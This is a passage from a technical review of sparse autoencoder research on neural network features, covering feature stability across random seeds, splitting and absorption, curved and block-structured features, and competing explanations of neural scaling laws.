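This pattern is compatible with on/off features. If the meaning stays the same across the top seven groups and the weak activations are interference or dictionary errors, a threshold would separate the weak activations from the rest, and the remaining variation might not matter. But weak activations could also be real signals from other features that the dictionary has failed to separate, or they could reflect low confidence. Error increased when Quirke and colleagues removed all variation in strength, which suggests that at least some of the variation carries information, though that information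 may not concern the feature's own meaning.

Experiments that amplify features are similarly ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues steered their Wikipedia model towards topics by activating codes associated with them. Football appeared in 7.5% of the generated texts without intervention, in 47.5% when they activated one football code in each of the selected codebooks, and in 95% when football codes replaced all eight active codes in each of those codebooks. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention, even though the network was trained with codes that are either on or off. Part of the increase probably comes from removing the other codes, which would have steered the text towards different topics.

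Mack and colleagues steered their graded-bottleneck models at different strengths and had a language model rate the results. The best rating for how clearly the concept appeared was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model. Fluency also declined less than in the ordinary model as the steering strength increased.

Such averages can rise gradually even when the underlying response is sudden. If each text switches topic suddenly, but at a different steering strength, the share of texts on the new topic still rises smoothly. Varying the strength of an active feature would distinguish gradual from sudden responses only if researchers looked at one text at a time and used a measure that does not itself turn smooth changes into steps.

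## Whether there is a definite list of separate features

A feature can vary in strength and still be a separate item on a list. For example, "in French" and "mentions a dog" are two features, however strongly each is present. If a network's features form a definite list, different sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer should find the same features. A larger dictionary should add features that a smaller one missed, without splitting those the smaller one found. A large enough dictionary should also reconstruct the activation vectors almost exactly.

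### The case for a list

The best-known evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million entries on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some entries appeared to stand for security flaws in code, deception or flattery. According to Shi and colleagues, holding such an entry at a chosen value changed the model's output in line with the entry's description. Templeton and colleagues selected successful examples and tuned these values by hand, so the study shows that such entries exist but not how common they are.

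Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested editing more strictly. Given the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", GPT-2 small can predict that the next word is "Mary". Three facts about the prompt matter: which name occurs once, which name occurs twice, and which of them comes first. For each value of each fact, they computed a benchmark direction, the average activation vector on prompts with that value minus the average on all prompts. They then tried to change these facts inside the model using dictionary entries instead of the benchmark directions. Some autoencoders trained on prompts for this task, but without labels for the three facts, worked about as well as the benchmark.

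Chess is a useful test because the rules define exactly what there is to represent. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained dictionaries on a network that had learned from records of chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. Dictionaries can therefore recover much of a definite list where one exists. However, names and chess pieces are already separate items, so neither experiment shows that a network divides less clear-cut subjects in the same way.

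Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide more general evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 entries, 64 of which were active per token. They counted an entry as reappearing in another dictionary if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

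When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply. Many recurring entries therefore reflect something the model learned in training. There is also some evidence that features recur between models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that identifies corresponding features in language models with different architectures.

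### Names and random directions

People's ability to name an entry is weaker evidence, because they can also name random directions. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, annotators looked for a common pattern in sets of sentences. They found one in 80% of the sets that produced the highest values on a single coordinate of the language model BERT, 82% of the sets that did so on a random direction, and 14% of the sets picked at random. Similar sentences tend to have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Automatic explanations have the same weakness. Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the random GPT-2 could still score highly on them.

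Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the usual scores depend on what an autoencoder has learned in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values. The second could change each direction only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The third kept its encoder weights fixed, so chance largely determined when each dictionary entry was active.

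| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row comes from a different type of autoencoder than the others. The causal editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language its people speak, stay the same.

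Autoencoders whose directions stayed near their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones. This sounds damning, but the restriction is looser than it appears. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction $w$. The direction

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

satisfies the restriction, because its cosine similarity with $r$ is 0.8. But its similarity with the feature is 0.6, whereas that of a random direction is typically about 0.02. An autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features without breaking the rule.

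Completely fixed random directions are a better test. They do as well as trained ones at using a single entry to detect a concept, presumably because almost any concept will correlate by chance with some of the 73,728 directions. They do much worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Shi and colleagues add that fixed directions also did markedly worse in Makelov and colleagues' editing test. Editing is therefore better evidence for the learned entries than naming or detection.

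Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, this fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200.

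This test is hard because the compressed-sensing formula, leaving aside its constant factor, gives $20 \ln 160 \approx 102$ dimensions, slightly more than the 100 available. But the near-perfect result for one type shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Evidently, a dictionary can explain most of the variance even when most of its features are wrong.

### How entries change as the dictionary grows

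Larger dictionaries often contain several specific entries where a smaller one has a single general entry, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a smaller dictionary may have one entry for apostrophes, while a larger one has several for apostrophes in different contexts. The extra entries may reflect finer distinctions that the model makes, or they may encode the same features more efficiently.

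Suppose that each text is in one of three languages and is a contract, a letter or a poem. The model has six features, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and two of them are active on each text. A French contract then has the activation vector $(1, 1)$ in the plane of "French" and "contract". If an autoencoder has a separate entry for each feature, both values are 1 and their sum is 2. If it has a single entry for "French contract", with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, the value is 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly, but the usual penalty on the sum of values is 29% lower for the combined entry. An autoencoder with enough room can therefore reduce the penalty by learning the nine combinations instead of the six features.

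Splitting can occur even when there is nothing to combine. Makelov and colleagues constructed data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, for which the natural dictionary would have two entries. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with 1,000 random entries achieved a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary over a wide range of penalties. The extra entries presumably help to reproduce the random scatter within each cloud. In GPT-2, a single fact, which name comes first, was spread over at least ten entries, each active on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme.

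Leask and colleagues looked for combinations of simpler concepts in a GPT-2 dictionary by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the dictionary's 49,152 directions. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. They interpret many of the GPT-2 dictionary's entries as combinations of simpler concepts. But they examined only the dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself uses the simpler concepts as its units.

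A more troublesome effect is absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of a general one. Chanin and colleagues worked out why this happens. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $w_2$ the direction for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. The word "short" has both features, so its activation vector is $w_1 + w_2$. The autoencoder could use one entry for each feature, but it could also shift a share $\delta$ of the general feature into the entry for "short":

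$$w_1 + w_2 = (1-\delta)\,w_1 + 1 \cdot (w_2 + \delta w_1).$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, while the sum of the values falls from 2 to $2 - \delta$. At $\delta = 1$ the general entry is inactive on "short" and active on all other words beginning with S. The entry for "short" gets longer as $\delta$ increases, which autoencoders normally don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, its value rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead, and the sum still falls from 2 to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Since $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular, absorption doesn't require superposition.

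Chanin and colleagues found an example of this in Gemma-2-2B. One entry detected words beginning with S quite well but was inactive on "short", where an entry for that word was active. Deleting the entry for "short" lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, whereas deleting any other entry changed it by no more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed only the "begins with S" component from that entry. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and increased with dictionary size. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

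Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem and merge features that tend to occur together. The number of features listed and what each one covers therefore depend partly on the dictionary size and penalty that researchers choose. A feature may also have exceptions that people would never include in a definition, and these won't show up in its strongest activations.

### What changes with the random seed

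When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable entries fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. Their comparison on the same layer of GPT-2 shows that the type of autoencoder makes more difference.

| Autoencoder | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
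| Learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| The 64 largest entries per token | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible dictionary in the table is also the worst at reconstructing activation vectors. In a separate experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by collecting entries from several runs and starting a new dictionary from the most stable ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed the vectors almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

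The unstable entries also matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to allow for this difference, but deleting the unstable entries still did less damage to both reconstruction and next-token prediction. Unstable entries mostly responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% of those for stable entries.

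Individual unstable entries rarely reappear, but the space they span does, so a set of directions computed from one run's unstable entries also approximates those of another run well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds the same region of activation space but divides it up differently. They illustrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane were almost perfectly stable. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

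The explanation is plausible, but it fits a real model much less neatly. In GPT-2, the unstable entries effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. That is still a large space, though smaller than the roughly 80% that stable entries occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable entry arises in this way.

Stability across runs doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Absorption lowers the training loss regardless of the random seed, so it could well produce the same distorted entries every time.

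### What the dictionaries leave out

If a list of features is complete, it should account for almost everything in a layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share with the curve

$$0.186 + 2.708\, D^{-0.317},$$

where $D$ is the number of dictionary entries. This gives 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for about a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, but this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, and a different method might do better.

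Shi and colleagues report that the activation vector predicts much of the size of an autoencoder's error, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tend to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Part of the error may consist of rare features that the autoencoders have not found, as in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, in which case the list is unfinished. Another part may come from the autoencoders themselves, for example because the penalty makes their values too small. Engels and colleagues also propose a dense component that has no sparse description. If it exists, no list of sparse features can be complete.

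The unexplained part also affects what models do. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations of an 18-layer model through 10 million transcoder entries. Weighted by strength, 39% of the paths from input to output ran through error terms that no entry explained. This percentage cannot be compared with the shares of variance, because a component with little variance can have a large effect on the output.

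### Covering a circle with separate entries

Splitting and seed dependence are both to be expected if a feature is continuous. Take the turning elephant again, and the dictionary of eight directions whose entries looked like on/off features when only one could be active. Now allow two. An orientation between two neighbouring entries that are an angle $\varphi$ apart is an exact combination of both, with the values

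$$\frac{\sin(\varphi - \theta)}{\sin\varphi} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\varphi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the first of the two. At 15°, for example, the values are 0.71 and 0.37. As the elephant turns from 0° to 45°, one entry fades from 1 to 0 while its neighbour rises from 0 to 1.

Someone who examined these entries one by one would find eight detectors, each responding most strongly to elephants facing one way and more weakly to nearby orientations. Each would be easy to name, and editing it would change the direction the elephant faces. But they could not tell from any single entry that the orientations form a circle, or that the number eight came from the dictionary.

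The penalty always favours more entries. The table gives the share of the squared length that one active entry captures and the average sum of values when two active entries reconstruct the orientation exactly.

| Entries | Angle between neighbours | Captured by one entry | Sum of values with two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 82% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 95% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 98.7% | 1.01 |
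| 32 | 11.25° | 99.7% | 1.003 |

Four entries at right angles store the two coordinates with their signs, which is the most compact description of a circle but has the worst score in the table. Splitting can therefore continue for as long as the dictionary has room, even though there are no finer features to find. But the gains shrink quickly and the error tends to zero, so a circle alone wouldn't explain why the residue seems to level off above zero.

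The position of the entries is just as arbitrary. If we rotate all eight by 22.5°, the dictionary works exactly as well. Each new entry has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the nearest old ones, well above the threshold of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues use, so every entry in both dictionaries would count as stable. A stable entry may therefore be an arbitrary piece of a continuous curve, and the 52% of GPT-2 entries that are stable cannot all count as evidence for discrete features.

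*Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (Amil, Freire and Verschure, 2024) reports this kind of division in a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The researchers trained autoencoders on sound waves of continuously varying frequency. With a sparsity penalty, each unit learned to respond to a narrow band of frequencies, and the bands together covered the whole range. Without the penalty, no bands formed. When frequencies around 45 Hz were more common in the training data, more of the bands were near 45 Hz. The penalty differs from the usual one, but the experiment shows that the way units divide up the input can depend on the mix of training data rather than on any natural divisions in the sound.

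### Curved features in language models

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. To test whether these circles affect the models' answers, they copied only the circular part of an activation vector from one prompt to another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had most of the effect of copying the whole layer's activation vector. GPT-2 small answered only 8 of 49 test prompts about days correctly, even though its circles are clear.

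A circle of days is compatible with a discrete list, because seven entries could represent the seven days without loss. Shi and colleagues also mention a competing explanation, that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a similar circle. Even so, a plain list of seven entries would not record that Tuesday is next to Wednesday. If the model uses this arrangement to calculate with dates, the list omits information that the calculation requires.

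Quantities without natural units make a stronger case. In a 2025 study, Gurnee and others at Anthropic examined how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The model represents the count along a curve in a few dimensions, and manipulates this curve as part of the task. The dictionary entries cut the curve into pieces that do not correspond to any units in the task, even though character counts are whole numbers.

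Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for age, temperature, colour and years. When they moved an activation vector gradually along such a shape, for instance from one temperature towards another, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly. The intermediate points evidently carry information that later layers use, unlike the points between two unrelated texts, where the output tends to jump.

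They then compared how five types of autoencoder represent these shapes. An ideal dictionary would use a small, fixed group of entries that span the whole shape, just as two coordinates span a circle. None of the five types did this consistently. For the years, for example, individual entries responded to a limited range of years and overlapped with their neighbours, much like the pairs of entries on the elephant's circle. Some entries were active every ten years, matching the last digit, while others matched the decade. The autoencoders needed far more entries than a shape has dimensions, and many entries were partly redundant.

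If a dictionary reconstructs the activation vectors well, the curve must still be present in the combined values of its entries. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble it by looking for groups of entries that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. Without labels, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, as well as one that nobody had searched for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Similarity between the entries' directions was a poor guide to these groups, because two entries that cover distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions.

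They caution that this grouping is unreliable when single entries respond to several things. The statistical model behind it also assumes that any combination of entries could be active, which Shi and colleagues note is false for autoencoders that always keep exactly $k$ entries active.

### Dictionaries of blocks

A dictionary made of small blocks of directions can also be used to find whole shapes from the start. Such blocks described activations from the image model DINOv3 in fewer bits than single directions did. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a method of this kind developed at the AI company Goodfire. In its simplest version, an encoder computes several numbers for each block, keeps the blocks with the largest overall length and sets the others to zero. Sparsity applies only to the choice of blocks, and the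 numbers within an active block can take any values, positive or negative.

One two-dimensional block is enough for the elephant, and dividing the circle further would not help. Two runs might produce different axes for the block, but they would recover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that this pattern explains their unstable entries.

Fel and colleagues trained such dictionaries on DINOv3 and on Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. One block in DINOv3 responded to arches, and its values changed smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. In Stable Diffusion XL, varying the values within a single block produced images of pretzels with different twists and knots.

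The curve detectors in the image classifier Inception v1 each capture part of one continuous feature. Researchers had known for years that the model contains neurons for curves, each tuned to a particular orientation. They later used sparse autoencoders to find more such detectors, which seemed to complete the list. Fel and colleagues then found one block that represents all the orientations as a continuum. One part of the block follows a curve through a full turn, while another repeats every 180°, which accounts for a puzzling family of neurons that also respond twice per turn.

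To find out how common such features are, Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it effectively used. If a block's values vary equally in two dimensions and not at all in the rest, this number is 2. If the variance in the second dimension is only a tenth of that in the first, it is 1.1. Across 32,000 blocks in DINOv3, the average was between two and four, and few blocks exceeded four. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have several dimensions.

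This estimate may be too high, because the method is biased. An ordinary autoencoder is penalised for every active entry, which favours splitting a continuous feature. A block-sparse one is penalised for every active block, however many of the block's dimensions it uses, which favours putting separate features that often occur together, such as fur and ears, into the same block. The blocks left most of their 16 dimensions unused, so the bias can't be overwhelming. But the results come from vision models, whose subject matter is unusually continuous, and language models may have a larger share of one-dimensional features.

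A dictionary of blocks is still a list, so features could be discrete at the level of blocks even where they vary continuously within them. For example, the dictionary can have one block for elephants and another for arches, with nothing in between.

### Some features or nothing but features

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The weak claim is that networks represent many properties as directions, which researchers can find and edit. The strong claim, often called the strong feature hypothesis, is that a network's entire computation consists of such features. If the strong claim is true, a long enough list of features would describe everything the network does, and researchers could check a model for dangerous behaviour by going through the list.

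The evidence for the weak claim is good: editing experiments change specific facts as predicted, and many dictionary entries recur from run to run in a trained network but not in a random one. But more examples cannot establish the strong claim, because it is about everything the examples leave out. The unexplained residue counts against the strong claim, at least for present dictionaries, and curved features count against the version in which every feature is a single direction.

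Defenders can reply that their claim never depended on features being single directions. Sparse coding still finds the local structure of a curve, and blocks can capture the whole curve, so a network's computation might consist of sparse combinations of blocks. This reply seems geometrically sound, but it makes the claim harder to test. A block with enough dimensions can describe almost any set of activation vectors, just as a dictionary with one entry for every training example would reconstruct the vectors perfectly without explaining them. The list of features is informative only if it is much shorter than the data and its blocks are small.

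Other objections apply to blocks as much as to directions. Some internal quantities may have no meaning that people could recognise from the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the text the program reads, and only someone who already understood the procedure would know what it was for. Networks may contain many such quantities, which could be perfectly discrete and still look meaningless to anyone who tries to interpret each one from the texts on which it is active.

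A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't represent as a separate item. When a chess program chooses a move after searching millions of positions, one can find where it stores its choice, but the reasons for the choice are spread over the whole search and may have no feature of their own. Nobody knows how much of a language model's behaviour is like this. To the extent that it is, even a complete list of features would need an accompanying account of how the network computes and uses them.

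## Why sparsity helps networks

Sparsity can mean that features are rare in the data, that few units are active on any one input, or that few weights differ from zero. A network can have one of these properties without the others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models in which about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, although a quarter of the activations are.

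The three kinds of sparsity have different claimed benefits. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a network can store more of them than it has dimensions and make fewer errors at a given width. Having few active units saves computation if the hardware can skip the inactive ones, and it leaves researchers with less to explain on each input. Having few non-zero weights saves memory and limits how many features one neuron combines. Rarity is a property of the data, so a network benefits from it without a tradeoff, but designers have to impose the other two kinds of sparsity and usually accept a tradeoff to do so.

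The most ambitious argument about rare features concerns scaling laws, which describe how a language model's average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size. Two competing explanations differ on whether learning is quantised.

### Scaling by adding skills

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns separate skills, starting with the most frequently used. The $k$-th skill is needed on a fraction $p_k$ of inputs, where $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If each input needs exactly one skill, the avoidable loss after learning $r$ skills is proportional to the sum of the remaining $p_k$, which is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, $r$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, so the avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of parameters reduces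 the avoidable loss by 24%.

The model also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a network must see a skill $\tau$ times to learn it, $D$ examples are enough to learn every skill with $D\,p_k \geq \tau$. The number of skills learned is then proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the avoidable loss to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is about $D^{-0.29}$ for $\alpha = 0.4$. Michaud and colleagues expect the loss to fall with the same exponent in the number of training steps.

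In the network with 500 parity subtasks, the loss followed power laws in parameters, data and training steps, but the exponents did not always match the quantization model's predictions. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time needed to reach the $n$-th skill is proportional to $n$. This makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal, which, according to the paper, fits published results better.

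The language-model test is weaker. The average loss of six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. Michaud and colleagues left out a seventh, larger model because it did not fit the curve. An exponent of 0.083 implies that skill frequencies fall as $k^{-1.083}$. To check this, the researchers needed a list of skills, which they tried to obtain from gradients. A gradient measures how the loss on one token would change if each weight changed slightly, so two predictions that use the same weights should have similar gradients.

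Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense. One, for example, contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the expected −1.083, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the parity network, where they knew the slope to be −1.4, it returned about −1.1.

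The agreement is therefore weak evidence, and the expected slope is uncertain. The theory predicts a power law for the avoidable part of the loss, whereas 0.083 seems to describe the whole loss. Fits that subtract an unavoidable part give larger exponents. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the exponent is 0.35. That would imply a slope of −1.35, which is no further from −1.24 than the original prediction was.

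A smooth scaling law also doesn't require skills to be learned in steps. Suppose that a network learns every skill gradually, so that after $r$ units of capacity a share $k/(k+r)$ of the avoidable loss on the $k$-th skill remains. The total is then proportional to

$$\sum_k k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,\frac{k}{k+r} \approx r^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty \frac{x^{-\alpha}}{1+x}\,dx .$$

The exponent is the same as before, and only the constant changes. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the integral is 3.3, compared with $1/\alpha = 2.5$ for the version with sudden steps. The power law comes from the frequencies. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

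### Scaling by reducing interference

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues to study how its loss depends on the number of dimensions $m$. The largest experiments used 10,240 features, 8 to 1,024 dimensions and an average of one active feature per input. Active features had graded values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

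Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored the most frequent features and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. With negative weight decay, which pushes each feature's vector towards length 1, the network stored nearly all of the features, which they call strong superposition.

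Under weak superposition, most of the loss comes from the missing features. If the network stores the $r$ most frequent ones perfectly, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac43 \sum_{i>r} p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the mean square of a value between 0 and 2. This is the sum from the quantization model with features in place of skills. The loss follows a power law if the frequencies do, and when the network stores exactly $m$ features, the exponent is $\alpha$. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly instead, the loss did not follow a power law.

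Under strong superposition nothing is missing, and the loss comes from interference. Suppose that only one feature is active and that its direction overlaps with the others by about $1/\sqrt m$. A bias of about $-c/\sqrt m$ with a suitable constant $c$ removes most of the interference, but it also lowers the readout of the active feature by $c/\sqrt m$. That leaves a squared error of

$$\frac{c^2}{m},$$

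so doubling the width halves the loss. Feature frequencies do not appear in this argument. In the experiments, the exponent was 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline.

Sparsity affects the size of the loss but not how fast it falls. In experiments with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues varied the average number of active features per input. The loss rose roughly in proportion to that number, while the exponent of its decline stayed close to 1.

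The result has limits. At most $m(m+1)/2$ directions can overlap equally at the smallest possible size, which is about 5,000 for 100 dimensions. Any further features have larger overlaps. If frequencies fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the features beyond the first $m^2/2$ could contribute a loss proportional to $m^{-2\alpha}$. The measured exponents roughly followed the rule

$$\max\{1,\ 2\alpha\},$$

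so the $1/m$ law holds unless the frequencies fall steeply. This rule is an observation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a slightly odd one, since a sum of two declining terms should in the end follow whichever declines more slowly. They suggest that training shifts the errors towards the features whose loss falls faster, but they have not solved the model.

To apply the theory to real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and each row of the output matrix as its direction. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the models have at most a few thousand dimensions. In four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to $1/m$. They then fitted the loss with

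$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ collects everything that does not depend on model size, and found $\alpha_m = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. For Chinchilla, the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$, which turns the exponent of 0.35 for parameters into $0.88 \pm 0.06$ for width.

Both values are near the predicted 1, though each falls short by about twice the stated uncertainty. The overlaps are not very informative, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Wider models are also usually deeper, which is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues suppose that the size-dependent loss is the sum of two parts, one from representing tokens in limited width and one from processing them in limited depth, and that designers keep the two roughly balanced. They would then expect to measure an exponent near 1, but this doesn't show how much of the loss comes from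 interference. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where recent models have grown mainly by adding layers.

### Where the predictions differ

| | Quantization model | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What a larger network adds | New skills | Accuracy on features it already stores |
| What sets the exponent | How quickly skill frequencies fall | Geometry, unless frequencies fall steeply |
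| If frequencies do not follow a power law | The loss does not either | The loss still does |
| Loss on inputs that need one skill or feature | Drops at a particular size | Falls smoothly with width |

The overall loss curve is not enough to choose between the quantization model and the interference model. The quantization model can fit any exponent because $\alpha$ is a free parameter, and with $\alpha = 0.35$ it reproduces the Chinchilla curve. The interference model could more easily have been proved wrong, because it predicted an exponent near 1 in advance. That prediction roughly held, which is some evidence for it.

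Losses on individual tokens should be more revealing. For most tokens, the loss in the Pythia models fell at several sizes, which is consistent with either model. The few tokens with a single sharp drop fit the quantization model better. But Michaud and colleagues had only one training run per size, and point out that some of the drops could be noise. Averaging over runs with different random seeds would help to settle that. It would also be useful to train language models on texts with artificially altered frequencies, since only the quantization model predicts a clear change in the exponent.

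Both explanations may be correct, each for a different part of a network. Liu and colleagues associate skills with the layers that process a text, and interference with the vectors that represent its tokens. Their toy network behaves like the quantization model under weak superposition and like the interference model under strong superposition. Its feature values are graded in both cases.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

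Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition, because their networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, recommend reducing interference. The two recommendations are compatible because they hold different things fixed. At a fixed width, storing a feature with some interference is better than dropping it. Kong and colleagues instead fix the number of non-zero weights and increase the number of neurons.

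One method splits each neuron of a trained network into several, gives each part a separate share of the original inputs, removes the smallest weights until the total number of weights is the same as before, and then continues training. The theoretical argument for splitting is that it reduces collisions, in which one neuron receives all the inputs of two different features. Suppose each feature depends on four inputs, and each neuron is split in two, with a random half of its inputs going to each part. A given part then receives all eight inputs of two features with a probability of about $(1/2)^8$. With twice as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

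In the simplest test, 32 on/off inputs formed eight groups of four, and the network had to determine whether any group had all four inputs on. With eight neurons, an ordinary network was right on 78.7% of test cases. Splitting each neuron in two and dividing its inputs between the parts raised this to 99.4% if each group of inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% if the split was random. A random split puts all four inputs of a group in the same part about one time in ten, so with eight original neurons, some groups probably had no neuron that received all four of their inputs.

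The gains were generally largest when networks had many features per neuron, as expected if interference was the cause. The same pattern appeared in image classifiers, where splitting roughly doubled the accuracy of some very narrow networks but helped less as networks became wider. In a classifier with 32 neurons, splitting each neuron in four helped about as much as having 1.2 times as many weights. On images, a split designed to keep related inputs together did no better than a random one, probably because the method did not find the true features.

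Extra neurons also add non-linear functions, which could improve a network even if interference did not matter. Kong and colleagues partly address this by comparing their networks with others that had the same numbers of neurons and weights, but whose smaller neurons could share inputs. The networks with shared inputs generally did worse. Accuracy also rose with each feature's share of the dimensions, measured by the same ratio as $D_i$. These results are fairly good evidence that collisions limit small networks. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture that language models use, and they note that practical speed gains depend on hardware that handles scattered weights efficiently.

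### Transformers with few non-zero weights

Gao and colleagues imposed much stricter weight sparsity to make language models easier to understand. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. A neuron in such a model connects to only a few inputs and outputs, so spreading one feature over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

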